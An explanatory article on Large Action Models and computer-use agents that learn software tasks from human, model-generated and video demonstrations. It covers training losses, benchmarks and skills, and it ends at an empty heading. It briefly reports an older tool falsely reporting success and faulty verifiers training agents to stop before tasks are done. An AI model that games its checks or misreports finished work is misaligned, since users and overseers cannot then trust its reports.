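# Large Action Models that learn interface tasks by demonstration: how they work and what can go wrong when they act for users

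## What is a Large Action Model, and what does learning by demonstration mean?

A Large Action Model (LAM) is an AI model that outputs actions in software, such as clicks, keystrokes or commands to other programs, rather than only text. Developers often build one from a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Action Models*, illustrate the difference with a request to buy a jacket. An LLM can write a plan for the purchase, but the user still has to carry it out on the shop's website. A LAM operates the website and completes the order.

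A model needs surrounding software to supply the current state of the screen and carry out the actions it outputs. Together, the model and software form a computer-use agent, which repeatedly reads the screen, chooses an action and carries it out until the task ends. Many developers now use the term "computer-use agent" instead of "LAM" for any system that works through screens.

Learning by demonstration means that the agent's behavior comes at least partly from recordings of tasks. Each recording, called a demonstration, contains screen images and the clicks, keystrokes and sometimes speech that went with them. Recordings of people suit these agents well because people and agents use the same windows, menus and buttons.

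### One cycle on a shopping page

Suppose a user types "order the blue rain jacket in medium if it costs less than $80", and the browser already shows the jacket's page. The software captures the page, which has a photo, a price of $74, a row of color swatches, a closed size menu and an "Add to cart" button. It gives the model this observation, the user's instruction and the list of steps taken so far, which is empty.

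The model outputs a next action, such as "open the size menu". A browser can't execute a description, so the system has to translate it into the right element or position on the live screen, such as a click 812 pixels from the left edge and 430 from the top. This step is called grounding. Some models output coordinates directly, while other systems number the controls on the page and have the model pick a number. The software then sends the click to the browser, the menu opens, and the next cycle starts with a new capture of the page.

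A trajectory is the ordered list of observations and actions from the start of a task to its end. The policy is the rule that gives the next action from the instruction, the history and the current screen. In a LAM, the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With weights θ, the policy assigns a probability π_θ(a | g, h, o) to each possible action a, where g is the instruction, h is the history and o is the current screen.

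Even small tasks take many cycles. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of how agents can reuse human recordings, collected 350 demonstrations of everyday computer tasks. The demonstrations averaged more than 30 actions each, although most took only a couple of minutes. An early wrong click changes the screens from which the policy has to choose later actions.

The cycle handles the click that places the order in the same way as the click that opens the size menu. The browser receives each as a position and a mouse button. Any extra caution about placing the order has to come from the model's training or instructions, or from a check that the developer builds around the model.

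### Screenshot, page source and accessibility tree

The software can show the model a page as a screenshot, as page source (the HTML code from which the browser draws the page), or as an accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a structured list of on-screen controls, with their names and roles, that software provides to assistive tools such as screen readers. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, prints the same wiki page in all three forms. In the tree, the link to the home page is one numbered entry giving its role (link), name ("Home") and state (clickable, visible).

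The accessibility tree can be far shorter than the page's HTML. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, gives the example of a form field labeled "Total Weight (kg)". The field takes more than 100 lines of HTML, mostly nested containers and styling, but only two entries in the accessibility tree, a heading and a text box with the reference number 39. To fill in the field, the model outputs a command to type into element 39, so grounding is little more than a lookup.

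When the model gets only a screenshot, it has to work out where to click, and small targets are hard to hit. In October 2025 Vardanyan tested OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on the kind of calendar used in online forms, with cells about 24 pixels wide for each day. The agent often failed to select the right day, sometimes after several minutes of attempts. That test is more than a year old and models have improved since, but it shows the kind of error to expect, where the agent has the correct date but clicks the wrong one.

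The tree also has gaps. Many websites leave buttons unlabeled, and a tree may not show that a dialog box covers a button. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their interface on a canvas, a single drawing surface whose individual controls appear in neither the source nor the tree. Vardanyan, who founded the browser-agent company FillApp, therefore favors combining the tree with selective screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop and mobile systems, gives agents only screenshots in its main protocol, to match what a human user perceives. It keeps the tree for alternative protocols and debugging.

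### Four ways to automate the same task

An employee files the same kind of expense claim every month. If the expense system has an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to send commands to another, a script can submit the amount, date and receipt in a single call. The script doesn't use the screen, so it still works if the page is redesigned. However, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AppAgent-Claw* that much everyday software can still be reached only through its graphical interface.

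A fixed macro replays recorded clicks and keystrokes. It takes little computing power, but it repeats the same actions even when the interface has changed. If the "Submit" button has moved, the macro clicks on whatever is now in its old position.

An agent with only an instruction can look for a button that has moved. But it has to run the model at every step, which makes it slower and more expensive, and two runs of the same task may go differently. It also lacks local knowledge. *Work2Skill* gives the example of a user who types "submit my reimbursement". The agent still has to find out where in the company's systems to file the claim, which receipts to include and what to check first. A very capable model might work some of this out by exploring, but exploring a live expense system is risky.

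An agent with a demonstration gets the missing procedure from a recording and can still adapt to the current screen. *Syll* (2026), an open-source automation system, is based on the observation that some operational knowledge is "easier to demonstrate than to describe". There is some evidence that demonstrations help. In *Work2Skill*, four models given written guidance drawn from recordings had mean scores roughly 3 to 11 points higher, out of 100, than the same models without it. However, the models were tested on the same tasks shown in the recordings, so the conditions were favorable.

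The line between a macro and a demonstration is blurry. Song and colleagues built a system that records a workflow once and replays it without running a model. For each click, it searches for a saved image of the target near the original position, then across the whole monitor, and uses relative coordinates only if both searches fail. It also checks that each action had the intended effect. Users can change some of the text it types, but the order of steps stays as recorded. The system can therefore handle a button that has moved, but it can't work out new steps for a redesigned form.

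### Where the name comes from

The term "Large Action Model" has had several meanings. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of the AI research group at the business-software company Salesforce, used it in the company's post *Toward Actionable Generative AI*, which Morrison dates to 2023 in *Large action models and the promise of true agency*. Savarese wrote, "I've come to call these agents Large-Action Models", meaning language models that can carry out tasks on their own. One of his examples is an agent that searches car-buying sites, contacts sellers and brings in the user for final approval. An agent can fit his description without operating a screen or learning from demonstrations.

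The start-up rabbit brought both ideas to a wider public. MacRumors' *CES 2024* (2024) reported that on January 9, 2024, it launched the r1, a pocket device running on what it called a Large Action Model. According to rabbit's *introducing r1, a pocket companion that moves AI from words to action*, the model "learns by demonstration", meaning that it observes a person using an interface and reliably replicates the process, "even if the interface is changed". The product announcement offered no test results to support this claim. Dataconomy later credited rabbit's researchers with coining the term "Large Action Model", although Savarese had already used it.

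Salesforce uses the name for a quite different kind of model. Its paper *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* introduced xLAM, a family of models designed for function calling, in which the model outputs the name of a software function and the values to pass to it. If a sales representative asks to cancel an order, the model identifies the order management system and calls its cancel function. Salesforce drew the training data from 3,673 executable APIs, so the models don't learn from recordings of people at work or have to find buttons on a screen. Shelby Heinecke of Salesforce told SiliconANGLE (2024) that a LAM is "a fine-tuned LLM that's been optimized for function calling".

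Wang and colleagues at Microsoft gave the broadest of these definitions in a December 2024 preprint, a version of which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2025. They define LAMs as models that perform actions in digital and physical environments. The actions may be operations on a graphical interface, API calls, robot movements or code. They used recorded trajectories to train a model to operate Microsoft Word, but the "expert" in those recordings was OpenAI's GPT-4o rather than a person. *Initial Steps in Integrating Large Reasoning and Action Models for Service Composition* (2025) is just as inclusive, listing robot motions, game plays and interface clicks among the outputs of a LAM.

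A buyer can therefore learn very little from the label alone. Two products sold as LAMs may take different kinds of action and learn from different sources of training data, so evidence that one reliably cancels orders through an API does not show that the other can find the right button on a checkout page.

### Programming by demonstration

Teaching a computer by showing it a task, which researchers call programming by demonstration, is much older than the term "Large Action Model". In Metamouse (1989), the user of a drawing program worked through one example of a repetitive task, such as sorting the bars of a chart by height. Maulsby and Witten explain in *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration* that Metamouse replaced the specific boxes in the example with variables, used fixed rules to guess which details mattered, and let the user correct its guesses. Eager, which Cypher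 presented in *Eager* (1991) while at Apple, watched continuously for repetition and offered to finish the task. IBM's later CoScripter turned a person's actions on a website into a readable script that others could replay.

All of these systems had to infer a general procedure from very few examples, sometimes only one. As Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby explain in *Characterizing PBD Systems*, the system has to determine why the user selected each object. A shopper who clicks the second jacket in a list may have wanted the cheapest jacket, the blue one, or simply the second one, and a single recording fits all three. More examples would narrow the choice, but participants in the user study reported in *PBD using version space algebra* did not want to demonstrate more than one or two repetitions. Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, described the task as guessing the intended program "out of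 an infinite space of possible programs". Lau also noted that no such system had achieved widespread adoption, and blamed much of this on poor usability. For example, CoScripter could go wrong halfway through a task and still report success, and few users watched closely enough to notice.

### Two senses of "learning"

Modern models have a broad knowledge of how software and shopping usually work, which Metamouse lacked. That makes a good guess from one example more likely, though the guess can still be wrong. This knowledge also means that "learning from demonstrations" can now refer to two different processes.

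One is training, in which a developer collects many trajectories and adjusts the weights θ until the policy tends to output the recorded actions. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had 2,192 successful trajectories in Word to draw on. The trained model does not access the recordings when it runs. Whatever it learned from them is spread across its weights, where a user cannot read it, and affects everyone who uses the model.

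The other is guidance, which happens after training, when the model's weights are fixed. The user supplies a single demonstration d, and the policy takes it as one more input: π_θ(a | g, d, h, o). This is an in-context demonstration. The model may never receive the raw recording while it performs the task. The system in *Work2Skill* first has a model turn the recording into a skill, a reusable procedure in plain text, and then adds that text to the prompt of the agent that performs the task. OpenAI's Record & Replay and the "Record a skill" feature of Anthropic's Claude offer this general approach to ordinary users.

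A user can open a faulty skill and correct the line that names the wrong portal, whereas usually only the model's maker can fix faulty behavior in the weights. But a skill can only direct abilities that the model already has. A written procedure may specify the 14th of the month as the delivery date, but the model still has to click the right cell in the calendar.

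## How does a model learn from many recorded demonstrations?

The most direct way to train a model to click the right cell in a calendar is behavior cloning, in which a developer trains the model to predict the action the demonstrator took at each step. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which can already interpret text and images, and adjust its weights on demonstrations. They often call this step supervised fine-tuning.

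### The loss and one training example

A demonstration with T steps yields T training examples. Each example pairs an input (the instruction g, the history h_t and the current screen o_t) with a target, the action a_t that the demonstrator took next. With N such examples, the developer searches for the weights θ that minimize

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_t | g, h_t, o_t).

This loss is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. If the policy gives the recorded click a probability of 0.9, the loss for that example is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which makes a batch of recorded actions more probable.

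A language model outputs an action as a string of tokens, or short pieces of text, so the action's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In *UI-Mate*, a Tencent technical report on a computer-use agent, Ding, Dou and colleagues (2026) average the loss over the tokens of each response. They compute no loss on the instruction, history or screenshot, which serve only as context.

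Wang and colleagues at Microsoft published the template for their training examples. Take the task of highlighting the words "Hello World" in a Word document, at the point where the words are already selected. The input lists the controls in the Word window, each with a number, a name and a type. It also has the user's request, the previous actions and the previous plan. The target is a short structured text that gives

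- the reasoning for this step,
- the control's number (37) and name ("Text Highlight Color"),
- the function to call (a click) and its settings (left button, single click),
- a status, either "continue" or "finish", and
- a plan for the remaining steps.

Microsoft's model works from text alone. A model that works from screenshots would use an image instead of the list and, usually, coordinates instead of the number.

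The loss counts only the recorded action as correct. If the demonstrator chose the jacket's size before its color, a policy that starts with the color gets a high loss, although both orders work. The loss also weights every action equally, including the click that buys the jacket.

### Recordings made by people

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public collections of human demonstrations. The team is separate from Microsoft's and is based mainly at the University of Hong Kong and the start-up Moonshot AI. Its data set, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks that people carried out on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers, averaging 18.6 steps each. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. A recording tool ran in the background on the annotators' own computers and captured screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees.

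The team must first convert a raw recording into the format that the loss requires. One task can produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so its software merges them into larger actions. For example, a run of key presses becomes one piece of typed text, and a series of scroll signals becomes a single scroll.

The software then has to pair each action with an image of the screen from before the action. For a click, it goes back to the moment when the mouse began to move, and searches backward from there for the last visibly different frame. It doesn't use the frame at the moment of the click because the mouse pointer is already on the right button. A policy trained on such frames could learn to click wherever the pointer happens to be, which is useless when the policy has to decide where to move it.

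A model trained to imitate these recordings directly, using about 27,000 sequences of screens and actions alone, completed only 4.4% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which a program checks the final state of the computer. The recordings showed what people did but not why, so the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out reasoning for each step, covering what was on the screen, what the last action had changed, whether that action was a mistake and what to do next.

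The team's largest model, with 72 billion parameters (weights), reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark with more reliable scoring. The two results are not directly comparable, since the models differ in more than the written reasoning. But the team also found in other tests that the reasoning was an important source of the gains.

AgentNet's annotators were allowed to make mistakes in their recordings. Earlier projects asked for perfect recordings, which contain no examples of someone noticing and fixing an error. In AgentNet, a reviewing model flags wrong or redundant steps. The policy isn't trained to predict the flagged steps, so it doesn't learn to imitate them, but a later step can include written reasoning about the mistake and how to correct it.

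Human demonstrations can also teach grounding as a separate skill. For *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had annotators design and carry out more than 10,000 everyday tasks in 87 open-source desktop programs. The annotators then drew a box around every visible control in about 56,000 screenshots, each showing the screen just before an action. The data set, GroundCUA, has more than 3.56 million labeled elements, an average of 64 per screenshot. The average element covers 0.13% of the image, about the area of a 52-pixel-wide square on a full HD screen.

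The researchers turned these labels into instructions, such as clicking the element to the left of "Files", and trained small models to output the matching position. They then trained the models on 10,000 more examples, scoring each predicted position by its distance from the correct box. The resulting models specialize in finding controls. In tests on whole tasks, OpenAI's o3 chose the action at each step and the trained model located it on the screen.

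Recordings of this kind take time and money. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of AgentNet at more than $32,000, or about $1.45 per task, and the work at six months. At that rate, a million tasks would cost $1.45 million. Developers have therefore looked for cheaper sources of demonstrations, including other AI models and published videos.

### Microsoft's pipeline: demonstrations from another model

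Wang and colleagues at Microsoft used GPT-4o as the demonstrator. They started by collecting 29,182 task-plan pairs from application manuals, WikiHow articles and a sample of Bing searches. Each pair matched a task, such as adding a border to a page in Word, with the steps for doing it. GPT-4o then generated harder variants, which brought the total to 76,672 pairs.

A general plan such as "Highlight text in document" is too vague to execute because it doesn't specify which text or which document. The team's software therefore matched each task with a template Word file and had GPT-4 fill in concrete targets and actions. The software then ran these actions in Word and discarded the task if a control didn't match the real application. GPT-4o examined the actions, the screenshots and the changes to the document, and the team kept only the 2,192 trajectories that GPT-4o judged successful.

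The team started from Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and trained it in four phases. The last column shows the model's success rate after each phase on 435 Word tasks set aside for testing.

| Phase | Training data | Offline task success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning plans | 76,672 pairs of tasks and plans | 35.6% |
| 2. Imitating GPT-4o | 1,757 of the 2,192 successful trajectories | 76.8% |
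| 3. Learning from its own successes | GPT-4o's successes plus 496 new ones | 79.3% |
| 4. Learning from a reward model | 1,788 failed trajectories | 81.2% |

Phase 2, behavior cloning, produced by far the largest gain, about 41 points. In phase 3, the model attempted 2,284 tasks that GPT-4o had failed and completed 496 of them. The team added those successful runs to the training data.

Phase 4 used the 1,788 attempts that still failed. The team trained a reward model, a network that scores an action in a given situation. They labeled every step of a successful run +1 and every step of a failed run −1, then adjusted the policy to favor actions with higher scores. These labels are crude, because a run that goes wrong only at its last step gets −1 for all the correct steps before it. Phases 3 and 4 together added 4.4 points.

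The small model outperformed GPT-4o, which scored 67.2% on the same test. The small model had trained on GPT-4o's successful attempts but not its failed ones, which helps explain the result.

The offline test compared the model's choice at each step with the recorded one, so a mistake at one step did not change the next screen. The team also had the model operate Word on the same 435 requests. It completed 71.0% of them, compared with 63.0% for GPT-4o with text input and about 76% for GPT-4o with screenshots. It took about 30 seconds per task, while GPT-4o with text alone took about 86. The model's score was 10 points lower in the live test than in the offline test. Some drop can be expected when a model's own mistakes affect what it sees next, but the change in scoring may also have contributed, since GPT-4o judged whether each live task was complete.

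These results apply to a narrow setting. The live test used the same document templates as the training setup, and the training trajectories averaged just over two steps. The experiment shows that cloning can teach a small language model to operate one program quickly, but it is weak evidence about long tasks or unfamiliar websites.

### Turning video into demonstrations

YouTube has a vast number of software tutorials, but the videos don't record where people clicked or which keys they pressed, and the cloning loss requires an action for every screen. An inverse dynamics model can supply the missing actions by inferring each one from the screens before and after it. This is easier than deciding what to do, because the later screen shows the result. If a size menu has just opened, the person probably clicked on it.

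Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, applied this idea to YouTube tutorials. They started from search terms such as "Excel tutorial" and collected about 55,000 videos, or 10,000 hours. They then used a program that detects the mouse pointer to remove footage of talking heads and slides, which left 7,377 hours of people using software.

The system converts this footage into training examples in three steps:

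1. One model finds the actions in time. For instance, it may mark a click between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds.
2. Another model examines that short clip and recovers the details, such as the position of the click or the text that the person typed.
3. GPT-5 writes a rationale for the action. Its input includes the screens before and after the action and a transcript of the narration from about a minute on either side.

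From 39,000 videos, the system produced 1.52 million steps. The trajectories average 39 steps, about twice the length of those in AgentNet.

Many of the recovered actions are wrong. On 23 hours of video with known actions, the detector found about 70% of the actions, and 88% of its detections were correct. It found 76% of the clicks but only 8% of the individual key presses, which often change little on the screen. Reviewers checked 500 of the detailed predictions on new YouTube videos and judged 66% correct.

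Because of these errors, Lu and colleagues used the videos only for a first stage of training, followed by a second stage on clean human demonstrations. Their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, completed 4.5% of OSWorld tasks before this training. It reached 9.3% on OSWorld-Verified with the human demonstrations alone and 15.8% with the video stage first. With half of the video data, it reached 13.3%, so the second half helped, but less than the first.

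The video stage also seems to have helped the model benefit from being allowed more actions. When the researchers raised the limit from 20 to 50 actions per task, the model's score rose from 14.1% to 15.8%, while the score of the model without the video stage stayed at about 9.3%. The researchers attribute this difference to the length of the video trajectories.

However, the model got worse at detecting when to stop. On an offline test built from AgentNet, it correctly ended the task in 24% of cases, compared with 59% without the video stage. This may be because the actions extracted from the videos do not include one for declaring a task finished. An agent that doesn't detect that an order has gone through might try to place it again.

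*Watch and Learn*, by Song and colleagues at Google and Ohio State University, uses a simpler inverse dynamics model. It takes two consecutive frames and predicts a single action, which can be click, release, scroll, type, wait or move. Where needed, it also predicts a position or the typed text. To train it, the team ran a program that browsed live web pages and recorded more than 600,000 screen transitions with the action that caused each, so the training required no human recordings. The model then labeled 53,125 tutorial videos covering 69 applications.

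This study gives the clearest evidence that label accuracy matters. Its model recovered the complete action in 91.7% of test transitions from the automated browsing, compared with 72.3% for TongUI, an earlier method that prompts an existing agent to guess the action. The study then used both methods to label the same videos and trained an existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, separately on each set of labels. The agent's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 27.3% to 31.1% with the more accurate labels but fell to 23.8% with TongUI's. Training on many badly labeled demonstrations can therefore make an agent worse.

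The accuracy figures from the two video projects aren't directly comparable because the 91.7% comes from automated browsing, while the 66% in *VideoAgentTrek* comes from real tutorials, which are harder to interpret. Their final scores are also hard to compare because the projects report different starting scores for the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Song and colleagues raised its score from 1.9% to 13.0% without a separate stage of human-labeled demonstrations, while Lu and colleagues report a starting score of 4.5%.

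### Why small errors add up

Behavior cloning trains the policy on screens that the demonstrator reached, but when the policy runs, its own actions determine which screens it reaches. Suppose an agent ordering the jacket clicks an advertisement next to the size menu by mistake. If the demonstrations contain no page like the one that opens, the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong. Another wrong action can take it even further from its training data, a problem researchers call compounding error.

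A standard result in imitation learning shows how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy makes an error at a given step while it is still on the demonstrator's path. In the worst case the policy never recovers, so a first error at step t spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 steps in total. Adding up the possibilities for every t gives an upper limit on the expected number of spoiled steps:

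ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

This limit grows roughly with the square of the task's length. If each error spoiled only its own step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be εT. With an error rate of 2% and a task of 35 steps, similar in length to the everyday tasks in *Work2Skill*, isolated errors would spoil 0.7 steps on average, while the worst-case limit is 12.6. Doubling the task to 70 steps doubles the average for isolated errors and roughly quadruples the worst-case limit.

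Users usually care most about whether the whole task succeeds. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one, it has about a 49% chance (0.98^35) of completing a 35-step task. At 99% per step, the chance would be about 70%. To complete nine out of ten such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. Microsoft's final model chose correctly at 86.2% of steps in the offline test. If the test tasks were as short as the training ones and errors were independent, it would have completed about 72% of tasks, but it completed 81.2%. Its errors were probably concentrated in a few difficult tasks. Agents can also recover from some errors, and the corrected mistakes in AgentNet are meant to teach them how. An agent can reopen a menu that it closed by accident,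 but it often can't take back a payment.

### Why developers add reinforcement learning

One remedy for compounding error is to train the policy on the screens it reaches by itself, as reinforcement learning does. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. Because the score depends on the result, the agent can get credit for taking a route no demonstrator took, or for noticing a mistake and fixing it.

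*UI-Mate* first trains its agent with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to output valid actions, find controls and follow common workflows. Without this stage, a weak agent might almost never complete a task, and the second stage, reinforcement learning, would have few successes to build on. Each task in the second stage comes with a computer environment in a fixed starting state and a verifier, a program that inspects the final state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

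The system runs the same task several times and compares the results. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, the comparison doesn't show which actions were better, so the system drops that group. Otherwise, it subtracts a baseline from each attempt's score and makes the actions in that attempt more probable if the difference is positive or less probable if it is negative.

The choice of baseline matters because failed attempts tend to be longer. Suppose two attempts succeed in 20 turns each and two fail after 60 turns each. A simple average of the four scores gives a baseline of 0.5, so each of the 40 successful turns would count +0.5 and each of the 120 failed turns −0.5, giving the failures three times as much total weight. The Tencent team instead weights the average by the number of turns, which gives a baseline of 40/160, or 0.25. Each successful turn then counts +0.75 and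 each failed turn −0.25, so successes and failures have equal total weight.

A single score for a long attempt still doesn't identify the step that caused a failure, which was also the problem with Microsoft's +1 and −1 labels. The Tencent team had a teacher model mark the steps that made progress, caused an error or repaired one. Combined with choosing more tasks from the agent's weak areas, this often brought the agent to a similar level with fewer than half as many training updates, but it did not consistently improve the final success rate.

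Reinforcement learning also depends on the quality of its verifiers. The team required each verifier to return 0 for the untouched starting state and 1 for a reference solution. A language model then audited verifiers that had passed this check and flagged about 18% as not matching the instruction. Some rejected valid solutions, while others tested nothing meaningful or checked the wrong thing. A verifier that accepts unfinished work trains the agent to stop before the task is complete, and the team found that its smaller model was more susceptible to this.

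An agent needs repeated attempts to learn by practice. A developer can reset a virtual computer hundreds of times but can't return hundreds of purchases to a real shop, so agents have to practice buying and paying mostly on simulated websites.

The supply of suitable practice tasks is growing. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*CUA-Lite*, 2026) combined 12 benchmarks and lightweight copies of a desktop environment into an open platform of more than 30,000 tasks that a program can check. They found that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the platform improved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

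### Current scores

In August 2026, the larger of Tencent's two models, UI-Mate-27B, scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, while its base model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 52.5%. The 24.5-point gain reflects the whole training program, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The best open model of 2025, reported in *OpenCUA*, had scored 45.0% with more than twice as many parameters.

Closed models scored higher in *UI-Mate*'s comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at 83.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 81.2% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. These figures are from August 2026, so the best score is probably higher now.

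A model can score well on OSWorld-Verified and still fail at longer work. The Tencent team also built OSWorkerBench, which has 100 office tasks, nearly all involving at least two applications. UI-Mate-27B earned 76.9% of the available partial credit but fully completed only 41.0% of the tasks. The best model tested, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed 71.0%. UI-Mate-27B often failed near the end, for example by leaving a field empty or not sending a final notification.

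Compounding error helps explain the gap between partial and full success, because an agent that is right at almost every step can still fail most of its long tasks. UI-Mate-27B took a median of 71 turns per task. Under the simple assumptions above, a 41% success rate over 71 turns corresponds to an accuracy of about 98.7% per turn.

### How much still depends on human demonstrations

Some systems no longer get most of their training data from human recordings. For *UI-Mate*, agents generated many trajectories, and the team kept only those where a judging model found evidence for every required result. But agents mostly succeed at tasks they can already do, and short tasks that need few resources tend to dominate the data. The team therefore added human recordings of real workflows to cover rarer situations. It also took some of its task instructions from AgentNet.

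The team had to repair these recordings before using them. In some screenshots the pointer revealed the target, as in the AgentNet recordings, and in others the page had not finished loading. The team replaced these screenshots with earlier or later frames. It then had a teacher model add the missing reasoning while leaving the person's actions unchanged.

Methods that seem to avoid human demonstrations often rely on them indirectly. Lu and colleagues trained their video-labeling models on human recordings from the OpenCUA project and used human demonstrations again in the second stage of training. *Watch and Learn* trains its labeling model without human recordings, but the tutorials it labels are demonstrations by people. Microsoft generated its action data with GPT-4o, but much of the advice behind that data came from manuals and how-to articles written for people.

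The developers of the leading closed models keep their training data and methods secret, as *OpenCUA* notes, so it is harder to tell how much those models depend on human demonstrations. The public evidence suggests that human recordings remain valuable for teaching basic skills and tasks that agents can't yet do reliably. This gives developers a reason to keep recording people at work, despite the privacy risks.

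For private procedures that no training set covers, UI-Mate-27B can also take a single demonstration as guidance while it works.

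## How can a single demonstration teach a trained model a new task?

An in-context demonstration doesn't change the model's weights, so the software has to supply it again for every run. A recording consists mostly of images and mouse positions, and most of the work is turning it into a description that still makes sense when the page or the task has changed.

### From a recording to a skill

Suppose a user who orders a printer cartridge every few months records the purchase once. Already logged in to one shop's website, they search for a black K210 cartridge, add one priced at $40 to the cart, choose a saved card and place the order. The recorded log has 40 events, excluding mouse movements. Software can merge these into ten actions, which a model can then group into four subtasks.

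| Subtask | Raw events | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the cartridge | Mouse press and release at (702, 96); ten key presses and releases; Enter press and release; mouse press and release at (388, 412) | Click the search box; type "k210 black"; press Enter; click the first result |
| 2. Fill the cart | Four scroll signals; mouse presses and releases at (1105, 640) and (1240, 60) | Scroll down; click "Add to cart"; open the cart |
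| 3. Review the order | Mouse presses and releases at (1098, 510) and (412, 377) | Click "Check out"; choose the saved card |
| 4. Place the order | Mouse press and release at (1102, 702) | Click "Place order" |

*ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that does the first part of this work. Its recorder saves 30 frames per second along with a log of clicks, key presses and scrolling. The software joins consecutive key presses into typed text and applies any backspaces, so the result matches what the user finally entered. It also removes the extra single click logged before every double click. This kind of cleanup can make a log much shorter. In a restaurant booking from *Work2Skill* that lasted about two and a half minutes, 176 input events became 37 actions.

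The recorded click position (388, 412) no longer identifies the right item once the shop lists its results in a different order, so the system has to work out what the user clicked on. ShowUI-Aloha marks the click with a red X and gives a vision-language model two images, the full screen and a close-up. For each action, the model writes short descriptions of what is on the screen, what the user probably intends, what the action is and how the screen should change. The recorder in *Work2Skill* also looks up the control in the accessibility tree where it can, so its record of a click might include the label "push button - Calendar".

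A model then writes the skill. In *Work2Skill*, an agent first reads the task instruction and then looks through the action log, the images and the video for whatever it needs. It can draft a step, notice that a click is unclear and go back to the video to check what happened next. Its instructions are to replace details such as names and dates with inputs, and to keep the rules for choosing items, the required order and the checks. It should leave out coordinates, timestamps and accidental clicks. A skill for the cartridge purchase might look like this:

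> **Order a printer cartridge**
>
> Use this skill when the user asks to buy a cartridge from this shop.
>
> Inputs: cartridge model and color; quantity; price limit, if the user gives one.
>
> 1. Search for the model. Open the result whose title matches the model and color. *Done when* the product page shows both.
> 2. Set the quantity and add the cartridge to the cart. *Done when* the cart lists the right cartridge and quantity and nothing else.
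> 3. Go to checkout and choose the saved card. *Done when* the review page shows the right item, quantity, address and card, and a total within any price limit.
> 4. Click "Place order" once. *Done when* the page shows an order number.

The model number and the quantity have become inputs, while the shop and the card stay fixed. These choices are guesses. For example, the recording doesn't show whether $40 was the most the user would pay. The skill also places the order without asking the user first, because the recording doesn't include a pause to ask.

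The software in *Work2Skill* checks that the skill file has the right structure and that the agent reread it after its last edit. It doesn't run the skill before saving it, so a skill can look sensible and still be wrong.

### Following a skill on the live page

Three months later, the user asks for one black K210 cartridge for at most $45. The shop has moved its search box, a newsletter pop-up covers the page, and the first search result is now an advertisement for another model. A macro would repeat the recorded clicks in the old places. An agent with the skill can close the pop-up, which the skill doesn't mention, find the search box and pick the result with the right title. The price is now $42, so the agent opens the review page, compares the details with the request, places the order and stops when it sees an order number.

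*UI-Mate* gives a precise version of this process. A demonstration d is an ordered list of N subtasks, d = (s_1, …, s_N), and each subtask has three parts:

s_n = (ℓ_n, v_n, u_n).

Here ℓ_n is the goal in plain language, v_n is a completion criterion that the agent can check on the screen, and u_n lists the recorded steps in words. In the cartridge example, ℓ_2 is to put the cartridge in the cart, v_2 requires the cart to list only the right cartridge, in the right quantity, and u_2 describes the scrolling and the two clicks.

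A pointer n_t marks the current subtask at step t. The software uses it to build a view of the workflow, w_t, which has a checklist of all N goals but the criterion and steps of the current subtask only. The policy takes this view as an extra input, alongside the instruction g, the history h_t and the screen o_t:

π_θ(a_t | g, h_t, o_t, w_t).

The agent also gets one new action, "subtask complete", which it should output when the screen meets the criterion. The pointer then moves as follows:

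- n_{t+1} = min(n_t + 1, N) if a_t is "subtask complete";
- n_{t+1} = n_t otherwise.

Progress therefore depends on what is on the screen, not on how many steps the agent has taken. If the shop asks the user to choose a delivery date before checkout, the agent can take a few extra steps while the pointer stays where it is.

The Tencent team hides the details of the other subtasks because the model could lose track of its progress and follow steps from later stages when it received the whole demonstration at once. The recordings can also be long. One demonstration of building a simple game has 323 actions in seven subtasks.

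The steps in u_n are only advice. They contain no coordinates, and if they conflict with the live screen, the agent should go by the screen. The team trained the model to do this on three kinds of examples. In most, the workflow matches the screen. In the others, the model has to correct steps that don't fit or ignore an irrelevant workflow. The training workflows also omit routine actions such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, so the model can't succeed by copying the next line. On real tasks, the trained model gets the full list of steps, which the team found works better.

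One weakness of this design is that the model itself judges whether the screen meets the criterion. If it overlooks a second cartridge in the cart and marks the subtask complete, the workflow moves on to checkout, and the pointer can't move back. The model has another chance to notice the extra cartridge when it checks the review page. Unlike a benchmark, a live shop has no verifier to inspect the final result, and even if it did, the order might already have gone through.

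### Repeating the demonstrated task

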